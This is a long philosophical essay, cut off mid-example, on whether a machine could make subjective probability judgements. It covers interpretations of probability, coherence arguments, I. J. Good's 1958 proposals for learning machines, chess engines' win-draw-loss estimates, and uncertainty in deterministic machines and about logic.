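# Could a machine make probability judgements?

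## What does it mean to have a subjective probability?

A subjective probability measures how strongly someone believes something, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Philosophers also call it a degree of belief or a credence. People act on degrees of belief when they pack an umbrella, buy insurance or step off a kerb, mostly without putting numbers on them. Bayesian statisticians and decision theorists assign the numbers explicitly.

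All of these believers are people. In 1959, the British statistician I. J. Good asked whether a machine could make probability judgements too. Such a judgement is a degree of belief, or a comparison between degrees of belief, that the machine reaches itself and does not merely deduce from the ones its operator fed in. The question is difficult partly because of machines, but also in good part because people use the word "probability" for several different things.

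### Four readings of "a 30% chance of rain"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sorts the concepts of probability into three broad kinds, which concern evidence, a person's confidence and the physical world. The entry treats long-run frequency as a version of the physical kind, but the two differ often enough that it helps to keep them separate. So if Anna says on Monday evening that there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, she could be talking about the evidence, her own confidence, the physical world or a long-run frequency.

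Anna may be reporting her degree of belief, in which case the 30% is a fact about her. Her neighbour, looking at the same sky, may say 60%, and both can be describing their own opinions correctly.

Or she may mean a frequency, that about 30 in 100 days like tomorrow turn out wet. The number is then a fact about the weather record, and she could look it up. But "days like tomorrow" could mean all October days, or only October days that follow a dry Monday. Each choice gives its own percentage, and keeping more records won't settle which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

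A physical probability is a chance that a physical set-up has, whatever anyone believes. On this reading, the state of the atmosphere on Monday evening gives rain on Tuesday a chance of 0.3, and would do so even if there were no people. Similarly, a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. The weather example is more contentious, because if the laws of nature completely fix tomorrow's weather, then on the philosopher David Lewis's view the physical probability of rain is either 0 or 1. Others disagree, as Weisberg explains in *Varieties of Bayesianism*. Classical statistical mechanics, the theory that accounts for ice cubes melting in water, relies heavily on probabilities between 0 and 1, although the underlying physics may be deterministic. If those probabilities were only states of opinion, they could explain our expectation that ice will melt but not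 the melting itself.

The last reading is credibility, the one rational degree of belief on given evidence. If credibilities exist, there is a correct answer to how confident anybody with exactly Anna's evidence ought to be, and Anna can get it wrong while reporting her own opinion with perfect honesty. It is a big "if". Rudolf Carnap, the chief champion of the idea in the twentieth century, tried to derive such numbers from the structure of a formal language and ended up with a whole family of formulas. Suppose a day can be rainy, snowy or dry, and nine of the last ten were rainy. Carnap's formula for the credibility of rain on the next day is

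(9 + λ/3) / (10 + λ),

where λ (lambda) is any positive number and controls how slowly experience outweighs an even split between the three kinds of day. With λ = 3 the answer is about 0.77, with λ = 30 it is about 0.48, and logic gives no reason to prefer either. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who did most to found the theory of subjective probability, doubted the whole project. He said that he could not perceive these logical relations himself, and he noted that other people disagreed about them.

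The four notions are related. Someone who learns that the physical probability of an event is 0.3, and who has no other information about how it turned out, should believe in it to degree 0.3; Lewis called this the Principal Principle. Frequencies are among the best evidence for an opinion, but they are not the opinion itself. In *Truth and Probability* Ramsey set aside the frequency theory to study "the logic of partial belief" on its own. The puzzle about machines needs the same step, because the doubt is over whether a computer can have a degree of belief. Nobody doubts that a computer can store rainfall frequencies, or that, like a die, it has physical probabilities of doing this or that.

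### The rules, and a bet that loses either way

Write P(A) for the probability of A. The standard rules, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933, come to this:

- P(A) is never less than 0.
- P(A) = 1 if A is bound to be true.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B cannot both be true.

Kolmogorov's full version extends the last rule to infinite lists, which is unnecessary in everyday cases. The rules imply that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), so if Anna assigns rain a probability of 0.3, she must assign no rain a probability of 0.7.

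Probabilities also shift with information, and for that there is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), as long as P(B) is above 0.

Suppose Anna gives a probability of 0.4 to dark clouds in the morning and 0.28 to dark clouds followed by rain. Then P(rain given dark clouds) = 0.28 / 0.4 = 0.7. If she sees dark clouds in the morning and learns nothing else that matters, the usual rule for updating beliefs is to raise her probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.7. Anna can calculate the 0.7 from the 0.4 and the 0.28, but apart from the extreme cases, the rules of probability don't determine the starting numbers, so she had to get those from somewhere else.

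Why should anyone's opinions obey these rules? Weisberg gives the example of someone who breaks them by thinking that rain tomorrow is 70% likely and no rain is 50% likely. Call him Ben, and suppose he will pay what he thinks a bet is worth. He pays 70p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket that returns £1 if it doesn't, so he spends £1.20 in total.

- It rains: the first ticket returns £1, and Ben is down 20p.
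- It stays dry: the second ticket returns £1, and Ben is down 20p.

A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. If Ben's two numbers added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could buy the tickets from him instead of selling them, and Ben would still lose. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules. Nobody can make one against a person whose degrees of belief follow the rules, which are then called coherent, and the argument would be weak if this converse were false. Ramsey thought incoherence was absurd because an incoherent person's choices would depend on the exact form in which someone offered him the options.

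The philosopher James Joyce found an argument for coherence that doesn't involve money, which a machine might have no use for. We can score Ben by squaring the gap between each of his numbers and the truth, counting 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't, and adding the squares. He gave 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, so he scores 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 if it rains and 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 if it stays dry. Had he said 0.6 and 0.4, he would have scored 0.32 or 0.72, closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce proved that something like this is true of every incoherent set of opinions, for a wide class of ways of measuring the gap.

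Coherence is a weak requirement, though. A person could be certain that some particular English sentence rules the universe and still be coherent. Ramsey wanted more, and looked at habits of forming opinions. If someone expects a toadstool to be unwholesome whenever he sees that it is yellow, Ramsey said, the strength of his expectation should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Someone who meets this standard is now called "calibrated". For example, about 80% of the claims that a calibrated forecaster puts at 80% turn out true.

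### Convictions, feelings and printouts

People usually talk about belief as all-or-nothing, but they also distinguish degrees of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will stay alive until his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well.

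An old puzzle about lotteries makes it hard to define outright belief as a high degree of belief, such as one above 0.95. In a fair draw with 100 tickets and one sure winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing. A person with that threshold would believe of every ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win. Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* surveys the main accounts of how credence, or degree of belief, relates to outright belief, and the question is still open. For the question about machines, it's enough that the two differ, because a machine could then conceivably have one without the other.

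A degree of belief can't simply be a feeling of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* points out that an ordinary adult believes a vast number of things, only a few of which can be at the front of the mind at any one time. While Anna is asleep, she still believes that her street will be there in the morning, and she probably felt nothing about it when she was awake. This doesn't settle whether something that never felt anything could have degrees of belief at all.

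When a weather app displays "30%", the display doesn't by itself show that the app has a subjective probability. People can also recite percentages they don't believe. If somebody painted "30%" on a wall, the wall would have no subjective probability, because nothing would use the number, change it when clouds gathered or happen because of it. The app is a harder case because its number comes out of a large calculation. Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations also require more than the presence of a representation in the head. It has to be ready for use in drawing conclusions and in working out how to get what one wants.

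### Three views of what a degree of belief is

Mentalism is the view that a degree of belief is a state in the mind that causes action. It is close to common sense. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that astronomers no longer count Pluto as a planet. Days later he opens an old textbook, sees the phrase "nine planets" and objects. Some state persisted in him and caused the objection. Most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this picture for outright belief. A mentalist about degrees of belief must add that the state can be stronger or weaker, and explain what its strength consists in.

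Mentalism need not rule out machines that make probability judgements. Jerry Fodor, one of its best-known defenders, held that thinking consists of manipulating sentences in an inner language, an idea usually explained by comparing it to a computer running machine code. But under mentalism, a machine's behaviour alone can't settle whether it makes probability judgements. We also have to ask how it produces that behaviour.

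Behaviourists prefer the outside. For them a degree of belief is a summary of choices. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the classic definition: your degree of belief in rain is 0.3 if 30p is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The attraction is obvious, since there is something to measure. (Ramsey had a subtler method, which starts from preferences of every kind and doesn't assume that the believer cares about money.)

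But choices depend on more than how probable people think things are. Anna may dislike risk, enjoy gambling, or want to mislead whoever is watching. The bet itself can also change the outcome, since a large enough bet on sleeping well tonight will keep you awake. Some bets make no sense as measurements because the winner could never collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Another problem is that no belief leads to a particular behaviour by itself. A woman who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she also thinks that umbrellas keep water off and would rather stay dry. A behaviourist who tries to define her belief by what she does must therefore mention her other beliefs and her desires, which he also hoped to define by behaviour.

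Functionalism is largely a response to this last problem. A functionalist defines a mental state by its causal role: what typically causes it, how it combines with other states and what it leads to. Anna's 0.3 is whatever state in her rises when clouds gather, falls when the forecast improves and, together with her wish to stay dry, leads her to take a light umbrella but not a heavy one. The definition covers the whole network of beliefs and desires at once, so the umbrella case is no longer a problem. It also doesn't specify what the states are made of. A clock can run on a spring or a quartz crystal, and on this view a belief can be held in neurons or in silicon, so long as the role is the same.

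Lewis had a version made for degrees of belief. It takes the set of probabilities and the set of utilities (numbers for how much each outcome is worth to the person) that together make the best sense of everything the person is disposed to do. Her degrees of belief are those probabilities. This version keeps a good deal of behaviourism, since it still starts from dispositions to act, but it no longer relies on single bets.

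The encyclopedia's entry on belief describes an alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. His conduct is entirely normal, but nobody knows what is inside him. A behaviourist can say from his conduct alone that he believes a field goal is worth three points, while a mentalist would want to see inside him first. Functionalists disagree with each other, because some include the inner workings in the role that defines belief and others, like Lewis, rely mostly on dispositions. The same disagreement arises if we replace Rudolfo with a computer. Many arguments about whether machines believe things are really about which of these definitions to use.

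### Determinism, randomness and two kinds of propensity

A machine is deterministic if its present state and its input fix its next state. A pocket calculator that starts in the same state and receives the same key presses will show the same answer every time. In a partly random machine, at least one step also depends on chance. For example, which of two states the machine enters next might depend on whether a Geiger counter connected to it detects a decaying atom.

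A machine can look random without being random. A program that produces random-looking numbers from a formula will repeat the sequence if someone restarts it from the same number. An engineer might wire a network by tossing coins, but once wired, the network may run as predictably as a calculator.

The word "propensity" causes confusion here because it has two meanings. Karl Popper used it for physical probabilities. In his sense, a loaded die has a propensity to land on six, much as a glass has a tendency to break, though not everyone who believes in physical probabilities accepts the comparison. In everyday English, a propensity is also a tendency to act, such as taking an umbrella on cloudy days. We can call this a disposition to act, meaning what a person or system would do in given circumstances, including circumstances that never arise.

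Two simple machines show the difference between a physical probability and a subjective one. The first has a Geiger counter inside and prints the word "rain" on about 70 runs out of 100, whatever the weather. Its physical probability of printing "rain" is 0.7, but this is not a probability that it will rain. The second machine is deterministic, so its response to any offer is certain. When offered a bet that pays £1 if it rains, it buys at any price up to 30p and refuses at any higher price. De Finetti would have called 0.3 its degree of belief in rain. Whether the machine believes anything is still open, but 0.3 is not the chance of anything it will do.

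A newcomer is likely to have four doubts about machines with degrees of belief. The first is that machines only calculate. They can work out 0.7 from 0.4 and 0.28, but somebody has to supply the 0.4 and the 0.28, and that is the part that takes judgement. The second is that if a machine's state and input already fix what it will do, it is hard to see how it could be unsure. The third is that machines are not alive. Anna gets wet if she is wrong about the rain, and nothing comparable seems to happen to a computer. The fourth is that a machine might only mimic belief. Just as an actor can shiver without being cold, a machine might bet, hedge and carry an umbrella exactly as Anna does while having no opinion about the weather.

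## Can a machine that follows rules make a judgement of its own?

Good built his answer around the doubt that machines only calculate. He gave it as a talk in January 1958, and an American magazine, Computers and Automation (1959), printed it in two parts as *Could a Machine Make Probability Judgments?*

Good's background helps to explain the argument. He was the Cambridgeshire chess champion of 1939, and during the war he assisted Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, using probability to break German naval ciphers. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) describes how Turing taught him there to weigh evidence with logarithms.

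Good began by narrowing the question, because ten meanings each for "machine", "probability" and "judgement" would produce a thousand questions, too many for a fifty-minute talk. He set aside androids, because asking whether a perfect artificial human could judge is the same as asking whether humans can. He also wanted a practicable machine, since in principle a computer could pass Turing's conversation test by storing an answer to every possible question. He would accept a yes if somebody could build, within about twenty years, one machine that made judgements about one limited subject. He warned that much of what he said about machines should be read with an implied "as if".

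### Judgements in, discernments out

Good treats a probability judgement as a comparison. You judge that your degree of belief in E, given F, is higher than your degree of belief in G, given H. For example, Anna might judge that rain is more probable given dark clouds than a late train is given snow, without assigning a number to either probability.

Good described a black box that contains the axioms of probability and the mathematics that follows from them. Judgements go in, and "discernments" come out, which are further comparisons that follow from those judgements. Suppose Anna judges that rain tomorrow is more probable than snow, and snow more probable than hail. The box outputs the discernment that rain is more probable than hail. If she had also judged hail more probable than rain, the box would reveal the inconsistency, but not which of the three judgements to drop. In that case,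 Good advised thinking again, honestly and unemotionally.

A computer can do what the box does, but Good did not count this as judging. He would say that a machine made probability judgements only if nobody could deduce them from the ones the operator had fed in. A machine could meet that condition just by denying whatever its operator said, so Good also wanted it to be capable of reaching a consistent body of beliefs, "at least after adequate training and mature consideration".

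A programmer has to tell the machine how to make its judgements. If he writes exact instructions, such as "after nine rainy days out of ten, give rain a probability of 0.77", Good thought we would call the instruction a rule for applying the theory, and the machine's output would be one more deduction. Good's own theory included some deliberately vague advice, which he called "suggestions", such as treating possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to favour any of them. He kept the suggestions vague because a precise one would become a rule or an axiom. People can act on vague advice, but it is less obvious how a computer could.

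Good concluded that the machine's specification had to be imprecise. A machine that printed comparisons at random would meet this requirement, but it would soon contradict itself. Good thought goals could guide a loosely specified machine towards sensible judgements. A chess program behaves as if it preferred winning to losing, and a betting machine as if it preferred more money to less. A teacher can use success and failure at these goals to train the machine without spelling out how it should judge.

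### Training a random network

One of Good's two proposals was a "partially random network". It would consist mostly of artificial neurons, each of which fires when its total input passes a threshold. The designers would wire much of it at random.

Training would work by reward and punishment. When the network makes a correct judgement, someone pours a chemical over it that permanently lowers the thresholds of the neurons it has just used. If a neuron's threshold drops from 5 to 4, for example, an input of 4.5 will now make it fire, so the network is more likely to make the same judgement again. After a wrong judgement, an antidote raises the thresholds. The dose can match the amount that the network won or lost in a bet. Good added that the method need not be chemical. Training should start with simple situations, and the reward or punishment should come soon after each judgement. A network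 that still failed after several fresh starts would count as "delinquent", and its makers would redesign it, perhaps with more neurons or a different share of inhibiting connections.

Good favoured random wiring partly because he worried that a systematic layout might build in prejudices that teaching could not easily remove. "Planning removes freedom", he wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the published version of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. He argued there that a large enough random network will contain every smaller network anyone will need, and that it offers more variety than a network joining every unit to every other, for the same spending on connections.

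In the same lecture, though, Good saw an advantage in pseudo-random wiring, which comes from a formula, because every copy of the machine would then start out identical. Such a machine need not involve any chance, and someone who knew the formula and the lessons could, in principle, work out each of its later judgements in advance. So the judgements don't need chance to be the machine's own. The randomness matters because it stops the designers from choosing the answers, and a formula unrelated to the answers does that equally well.

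Good thought that if a complicated network were trained successfully, we could fairly credit it with its own judgements "because we should not know how they were made". Its judgements would tend to resemble its teachers'. If nobody taught it while tired or drunk, they might also be as good as the teachers' best, and much quicker. Good thought the teachers should at some stage stop correcting the machine and let it learn from its own successes and failures, so that it could develop a "mind of its own".

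### A chess program that sets its own weights

Good's other proposal needed only an ordinary computer. Chess players calculate by working through sequences of captures and forced replies until they reach a quiet position, where nothing is about to be taken. They then have to judge who stands better. Good wanted the program to estimate the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss in these quiet positions. Between two perfect players each probability would be 0 or 1, though his modified axiom allows values in between until someone has proved the outcome.

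He worked with the odds of winning rather than losing, P(win)/P(loss), and took their logarithm. The log-odds are 0 when the chances are even, positive when White is better and negative when Black is. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which is why Turing had used them for evidence, and they allowed Good to treat a position's advantages as a sum:

log-odds = αa + βb + γc + …

Here a might be the number of extra pawns, b the number of extra central squares White controls, and so on. The weights α, β, γ measure how much each advantage matters.

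Good suggested that the chances of a win, a draw and a loss might have the form p², 2pq and q², where q = 1 − p. These would be the chances if each game consisted of two independent contests, White won each contest with probability p, and a draw meant that each player won one. He used statistics of master games to estimate the ratio p²/q² at about 1.4 for White at the start of a game. Then p/q = √1.4 ≈ 1.18, so p is about 0.542 and q is about 0.458.

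- White wins: 0.542² ≈ 0.29
- Draw: 2 × 0.542 × 0.458 ≈ 0.50
- White loses: 0.458² ≈ 0.21

He estimated that White's advantage at the start was worth a fifth of a centre pawn. A whole pawn therefore multiplies the odds by 1.4⁵, or roughly 5, and a queen, worth nine and a half pawns, multiplies them by about 5 million. The figure for the queen is hard to believe for games between humans, because a player who is a queen ahead sometimes loses that advantage by mistake.

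The program would start with random weights. For each quiet position, an instructor would tell it whether its estimate of the log-odds was too high or too low, and the program would adjust the weights a little. Good had not worked out the details of the adjustment and thought they had little philosophical interest, but his difficulty about rules depends on them.

Take a program with two weights, both starting at 0, and a position where White is one pawn up and controls two extra central squares. The program's estimate is 0 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 0, or even chances. The instructor puts the log-odds at 0.5, so the error is 0.5. A simple procedure is to add to each weight the step size (say 0.1) times the error times the size of that advantage:

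- Weight for pawns: 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05
- Weight for central squares: 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10

The new estimate for the same position is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.25, halfway to the instructor's figure. Using Good's formula with natural logarithms, the program's estimate of White's chance of winning has risen from 25% to 28%, and the instructor's figure corresponds to 32%. Each repetition of the lesson halves the remaining error, and the weights approach 0.1 and 0.2.

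Suppose a second copy of the program starts with weights of 0.4 and −0.2. Its first estimate for the position is also 0, since 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0, and the same lesson moves its weights towards 0.5 and 0. Both copies' estimates end up consistent with everything the instructor has told them. But for a new position with three extra pawns and one extra central square, the first copy gives log-odds of 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.5 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 1.5.

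Either answer is consistent with the instructor's judgement and the laws of probability, so neither is a discernment. Yet every step of the learning procedure was exact. A programmer can specify exactly how a machine should learn without specifying what it should conclude about any position, so Good seems to have been mistaken in inferring that the specification must be imprecise.

The finished program does follow an exact rule, 0.1 times the pawns plus 0.2 times the central squares, but it isn't a rule of the theory of probability. Such a rule would bind everyone who uses the theory, and the second copy ignores this one without breaking any axiom. Similarly, people can choose different values of λ in Carnap's formula for rainy days without breaking any axiom. A machine that runs the formula with its operator's λ is only deducing. If it chose λ by checking its own past forecasts against the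 weather, it would be supplying a value that logic leaves open.

### The thin sense and the fuller one

I. J. Good thought that general-purpose computers would "quite soon" make probability judgements in a sense he called "reasonable but rather thin". The program finds its own weights and uses them to evaluate quiet positions, but a human has chosen the list of advantages and decided that they should be added together.

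Good said it would be more convincing if the program could also choose the form of the equation. For example, a pair of bishops may be worth more than twice one bishop, which a simple sum can't represent. It would be even more impressive if the program could form new concepts, such as "doubled pawns", two pawns of one colour on the same file. But Good thought it wrong to insist on this, because few human players ever discover a new strategic principle, and people took a few hundred years to learn the importance of bringing their pieces out quickly.

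A precisely specified machine can form concepts too. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1956), in *An Inductive Inference Machine*, had already designed one, though only on paper and only for very simple arithmetic. The machine receives correctly worked problems as grids of symbols and looks for small patterns that predict a missing symbol. A useful pattern might be that a 1 straight after an equals sign has another 1 beneath it. The machine keeps the patterns that predict well, uses a short list of transformations to combine them into new ones, tests those, and repeats. Solomonoff gave almost enough detail to program it.

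In Good's fuller sense, which he called "very convincing", a machine would make probability judgements in a way we could not understand much better than we understand how humans make theirs. He expected this from a random network or, more probably, from an ordinary computer with random networks attached. In the IBM lecture he compared the computer and the networks roughly to the conscious and unconscious mind.

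### Would an explanation abolish the judgement?

It seems natural to tie judgement to ignorance of how it works, since we call a decision "a matter of judgement" when nobody can write out the steps. Good's lecture gives examples: you can recognise a man's face without being able to draw it, and one of the best breaststroke swimmers at Good's old school could not put into words how he swam.

But explaining how someone made a judgement doesn't stop it from being one. Suppose that on Tuesday some neuroscientists publish a complete account of how Anna arrived at her 0.3 on Monday evening. Their explanation doesn't change what her opinion was on Monday. If a judgement had to be something we couldn't explain, then either Anna never made one, or the paper turned her judgement into a calculation after the fact, and neither is plausible.

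The chess example has the same problem, because whether the program makes judgements depends on what the observer knows. It counts as making judgements for a spectator, but only as calculating for an engineer who has a printout of its weights. If she lost the printout and forgot the numbers, it would count as making judgements for her too. Even a program that only ran Good's black box could count as making judgements if its code were too messy to follow.

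Good pointed out that experimenters could work out the program's weights from its play, and that psychologists could similarly discover how people judge. He said that, for all we know, humans judge by unconscious calculation. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people judge and machines merely compute, because it treats the two alike. But it fits badly with counting something as a judgement only while we don't know how it was made, because people's judgements could then also stop counting once experiments explained them.

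His fuller sense is more careful because it only compares machines with people. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, a fully understood machine would be no worse off than we were, and both could go on judging. But if engineers learned to read networks faster than neuroscientists learned to read brains, machines would, by this comparison, lose the power of judgement without changing at all, which is odd. If nobody can say how a machine reached an answer, that is better treated as fairly weak evidence that nobody put the answer in.

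Good's paper already contains most of a better test. Its condition about deduction concerns where the estimate comes from, but needs a small repair. An operator might give a computer a complete set of starting probabilities, including conditional ones for anything it might observe. If the computer then observes a million chess games and updates by the standard rule, each of its later estimates follows mathematically from the operator's numbers and the games. On a strict reading of the condition, the computer never judges anything, even if it ends up with far more information about chess than the operator has. The same would be true of a person who was born with a set of probabilities and updated them perfectly. It makes more sense to ask whether the operator's opinions alone would yield the estimate, or whether the machine also had to work out or learn something for itself.

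The estimate should also respond to evidence. If the games had gone differently, the program's numbers should have differed in a sensible direction. A machine that prints comparisons at random fails this test. So does one that contradicts its operator, because its output depends on what he said and not on how the world is.

Finally, the estimates have to be consistent with each other. Good's p², 2pq and q² always add up to 1, so the chess program's estimates for any single position are coherent, but its estimates for different positions might still conflict. If White has only one legal move, White's chances must be the same before and after it, but a weighted sum can easily give different figures for the two positions. To have a consistent body of beliefs, a program needs some way to detect and correct such conflicts, for instance by looking further ahead.

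However fully neuroscientists could explain Anna's 0.3, it would still have come from her, changed with the clouds and fitted her other opinions. An estimate can also meet these tests to a greater or lesser degree. A program that applies two weights to advantages a human picked adds only a little of its own. Good's "as if" still applies, because the tests can show that an estimate is the machine's own work but not that the machine believes it.

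### What became of the forecast

Good expected the fuller kind of judgement to be possible within twenty years of his talk, but left open whether anyone would build a really good chess program in that time. In the IBM lecture, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and the end of 1988. This guess assumed that one would be built within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

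Good was too optimistic about the date, but he described the method rather well. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program built around a neural network. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the network starts with only the rules, plays random games against itself and learns from the results. This is close to Good's idea of a machine that learns from its own successes and failures, except that Leela skips the stage with the human instructor. Haque (2021) adds that the stronger networks, which Leela's developers enter in tournaments, learn from the recorded games of the self-taught ones.

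Leela is a modern relative of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero's network gives each position a single value from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, as Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* explains. Since February 2019, Leela's network has instead given separate chances of winning, drawing and losing, which are the three numbers Good asked for.

Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives a sample output of 395 wins, 324 draws and 281 losses per thousand. By coincidence, the ratio of wins to losses is 1.4, the same as Good's figure for the start of a master game. For that ratio, his formula gives a 50% chance of a draw, but Lc0 gives 32%. The formula has only one free number, so any two positions with the same ratio of wins to losses must have the same chance of a draw.

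Good's formula does worse with Stockfish, another leading chess program. A Stockfish evaluation of 0.0 means equal chances of winning and losing, and Stockfish's FAQ puts the chance of a draw at that evaluation at nearly 100%. The figure is 98.7% in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), an entry in a public log of changes to the program. Under Good's formula, the chance of a draw can't exceed 50%, because 2pq is largest when p and q are both one half.

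Good's assumption that advantages add up in the log-odds has lasted better. The chess website Lichess converts an engine's score into a winning chance with a formula quoted in a forum thread, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* It simplifies to

winning chance = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)),

where c is White's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. The log-odds are just 0.00368c, a straight line, as Good proposed. One pawn gives a winning chance of 59% and multiplies the odds by about 1.45, where Good had a factor of 5, although the Lichess formula has no separate place for draws and so the two factors don't measure quite the same thing.

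Stockfish and Leela can both display chances of winning, drawing and losing, but they calculate them very differently. Stockfish's developers convert the program's internal score into these chances using a curve fitted to the results of past games. They used 3.1 million games for the version described in *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026). When they refitted the curve in September 2026, the displayed numbers changed but the program's play did not. The percentages are therefore more like the developers' judgement about Stockfish than the program's own judgement about the position. Good had conceded that his example was "a little forced" because a program may play well using a score that has no particular connection to probability.

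Leela has a better claim to making its own judgements, because no operator told it how often a position wins. Its estimates came from the results of games, and it uses them to search for a good move. The estimates can be inconsistent from one position to the next, and looking ahead removes only some of the inconsistencies. They can also be wrong about the games people care about, because the chance of winning depends on the opponent, and self-play is evidence mainly about games between copies of Leela. In 2023 its developers announced a way to rescale the estimates to make them more realistic.

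## Can a deterministic machine be uncertain?

A chess program's estimates could be entirely its own work, and each of them would still follow from its state and the position on the board. This bothers people for a different reason from the worry about rules. Being uncertain seems to require that something is open, and in a deterministic machine nothing is. As an argument, it runs:

1. The machine's present state and its input fix everything it will do.
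2. Anything already fixed has a probability of 0 or 1.
3. So nothing in the machine has a probability between 0 and 1.
4. So the machine has no degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and it can't be uncertain.

The opening premise just defines a deterministic machine. The claim that anything fixed has a probability of 0 or 1 is plausible for physical probabilities, though not everyone accepts it. But it is false for degrees of belief. Once Ben has tossed a coin and covered it with his hand, the result is fixed, but Anna can still reasonably be 50% confident that it shows heads. The conclusion seems to follow only because "probability" means a physical chance in the premise and a degree of belief in the conclusion.

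The argument that a deterministic machine cannot be uncertain also confuses the believer's state with what the belief is about. A deterministic machine that will pay up to 30p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains is certain to respond that way, but its probability of 0.3 is about the rain, not its own response. Similarly, even if it is already settled that Anna will be unsure at six o'clock, she will still be unsure then.

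If the laws of physics turned out to be deterministic, the argument would also imply that nobody had ever been unsure about anything. No discovery in physics could show that, so the argument must be flawed.

The machine could have reached a different opinion in one sense, because different clouds would have led it to a different number. A defender might say that real uncertainty also requires the machine to be able to reach a different number from the same state and the same clouds. It is hard to see why that would be an improvement, because an opinion that can change when nothing relevant has changed is less reliable.

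### An urn and a counter

Suppose there is an urn on a table. It is either urn A, in which 80% of the balls are red, or urn B, in which 40% are red, and the rest are white. A deterministic machine starts with a probability of 0.5 for each urn. Someone draws a ball at random, shows it to the machine's camera and puts it back. The ball is red, so the machine calculates:

P(A given red) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

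The top line is the probability that the urn is A and the ball is red, and the bottom line is the total probability of a red ball. If a second draw is also red, the machine repeats the calculation from its new starting point:

P(A given two reds) = (2/3 × 0.8) / (2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4) = 0.8

A simple counter could do the same job. A red ball doubles the odds on urn A, because red balls are twice as common there. A white ball divides the odds by three, because white balls make up 60% of urn B and only 20% of urn A. Two reds take the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. If the third ball is white, they drop to 4:3, a probability of about 0.57 for urn A.

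Nothing inside the machine happens by chance, so if someone restarts it and shows it the same balls, it will produce the same numbers. Its 0.8 probability that the urn is A isn't a chance outside the machine either, because the urn has been A or B since somebody put it on the table. After two reds, the machine's probability that the next ball will be red is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. The physical probability is either 0.8 or 0.4, depending on the urn, whereas 0.72 reflects what the machine has seen. Ben, who filled the urn, may be certain that it is B, and neither he nor the machine need have made a mistake.

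This doesn't show that the machine believes anything. A row of beads could keep the same count, and few people would say that the beads have beliefs. But adding a random component to the beads wouldn't bring them any closer to having any, so determinism isn't the reason they lack beliefs.

### Uncertainty about what logic has settled

The urn machine is uncertain because it can't see inside the urn. It is harder to explain how a machine could be uncertain about something that follows from information it already has.

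*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the computer's program might be unsure of its output because she hasn't seen the input, which might depend on a coin toss, or because she hasn't worked out what the program does. For example, the program might calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. She can work that out just by thinking, but not how the coin landed.

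The standard rules of probability leave no room for uncertainty about the 87,653rd digit. They give a probability of 1 to anything that must be true and 0 to anything that can't be. If the digit is a 7, it must be a 7, so a coherent believer has to be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. To be fully coherent, she would have to know every mathematical truth, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience.

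In 1967, the American statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi could obey the theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking responded that same year by relaxing the theory.

Dutch books show why the requirement to be certain of every mathematical truth needed relaxing. If a bookmaker knows that the digit of pi is a 3 and Anna doesn't, he can sell her a ticket on 7 for 10p, and she is bound to lose. That doesn't make her irrational, because a bookmaker who had looked inside the urn could do much the same to the urn machine, and nobody would call the machine irrational for it. Hacking proposed, roughly, considering only the possibilities that a person hasn't ruled out, which for Anna are all ten digits. Suppose that a ticket on the right digit returns £1. If she pays 10p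 for a ticket on each digit, she spends £1 and gets £1 back. If she pays 12p for each, she spends £1.20 and loses 20p whichever digit is right. Her opinions then have a real fault, which she can find without knowing anything about pi.

Good made a similar change to his axioms. One had been that logically equivalent statements have the same probability. In his 1958 talk he weakened this to require equal probabilities only if "you" have proved that the statements are equivalent. Anna can then give the claim about the digit a probability of 0.1 until she has done the calculation. Good later called a probability that can change through thought alone a "dynamic probability".

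For example, is 8,051 a prime number? A deterministic program could start from the fact that about one number in nine around 8,000 is prime, and then test possible divisors:

- Before any tests, the probability that it is prime is about 0.11.
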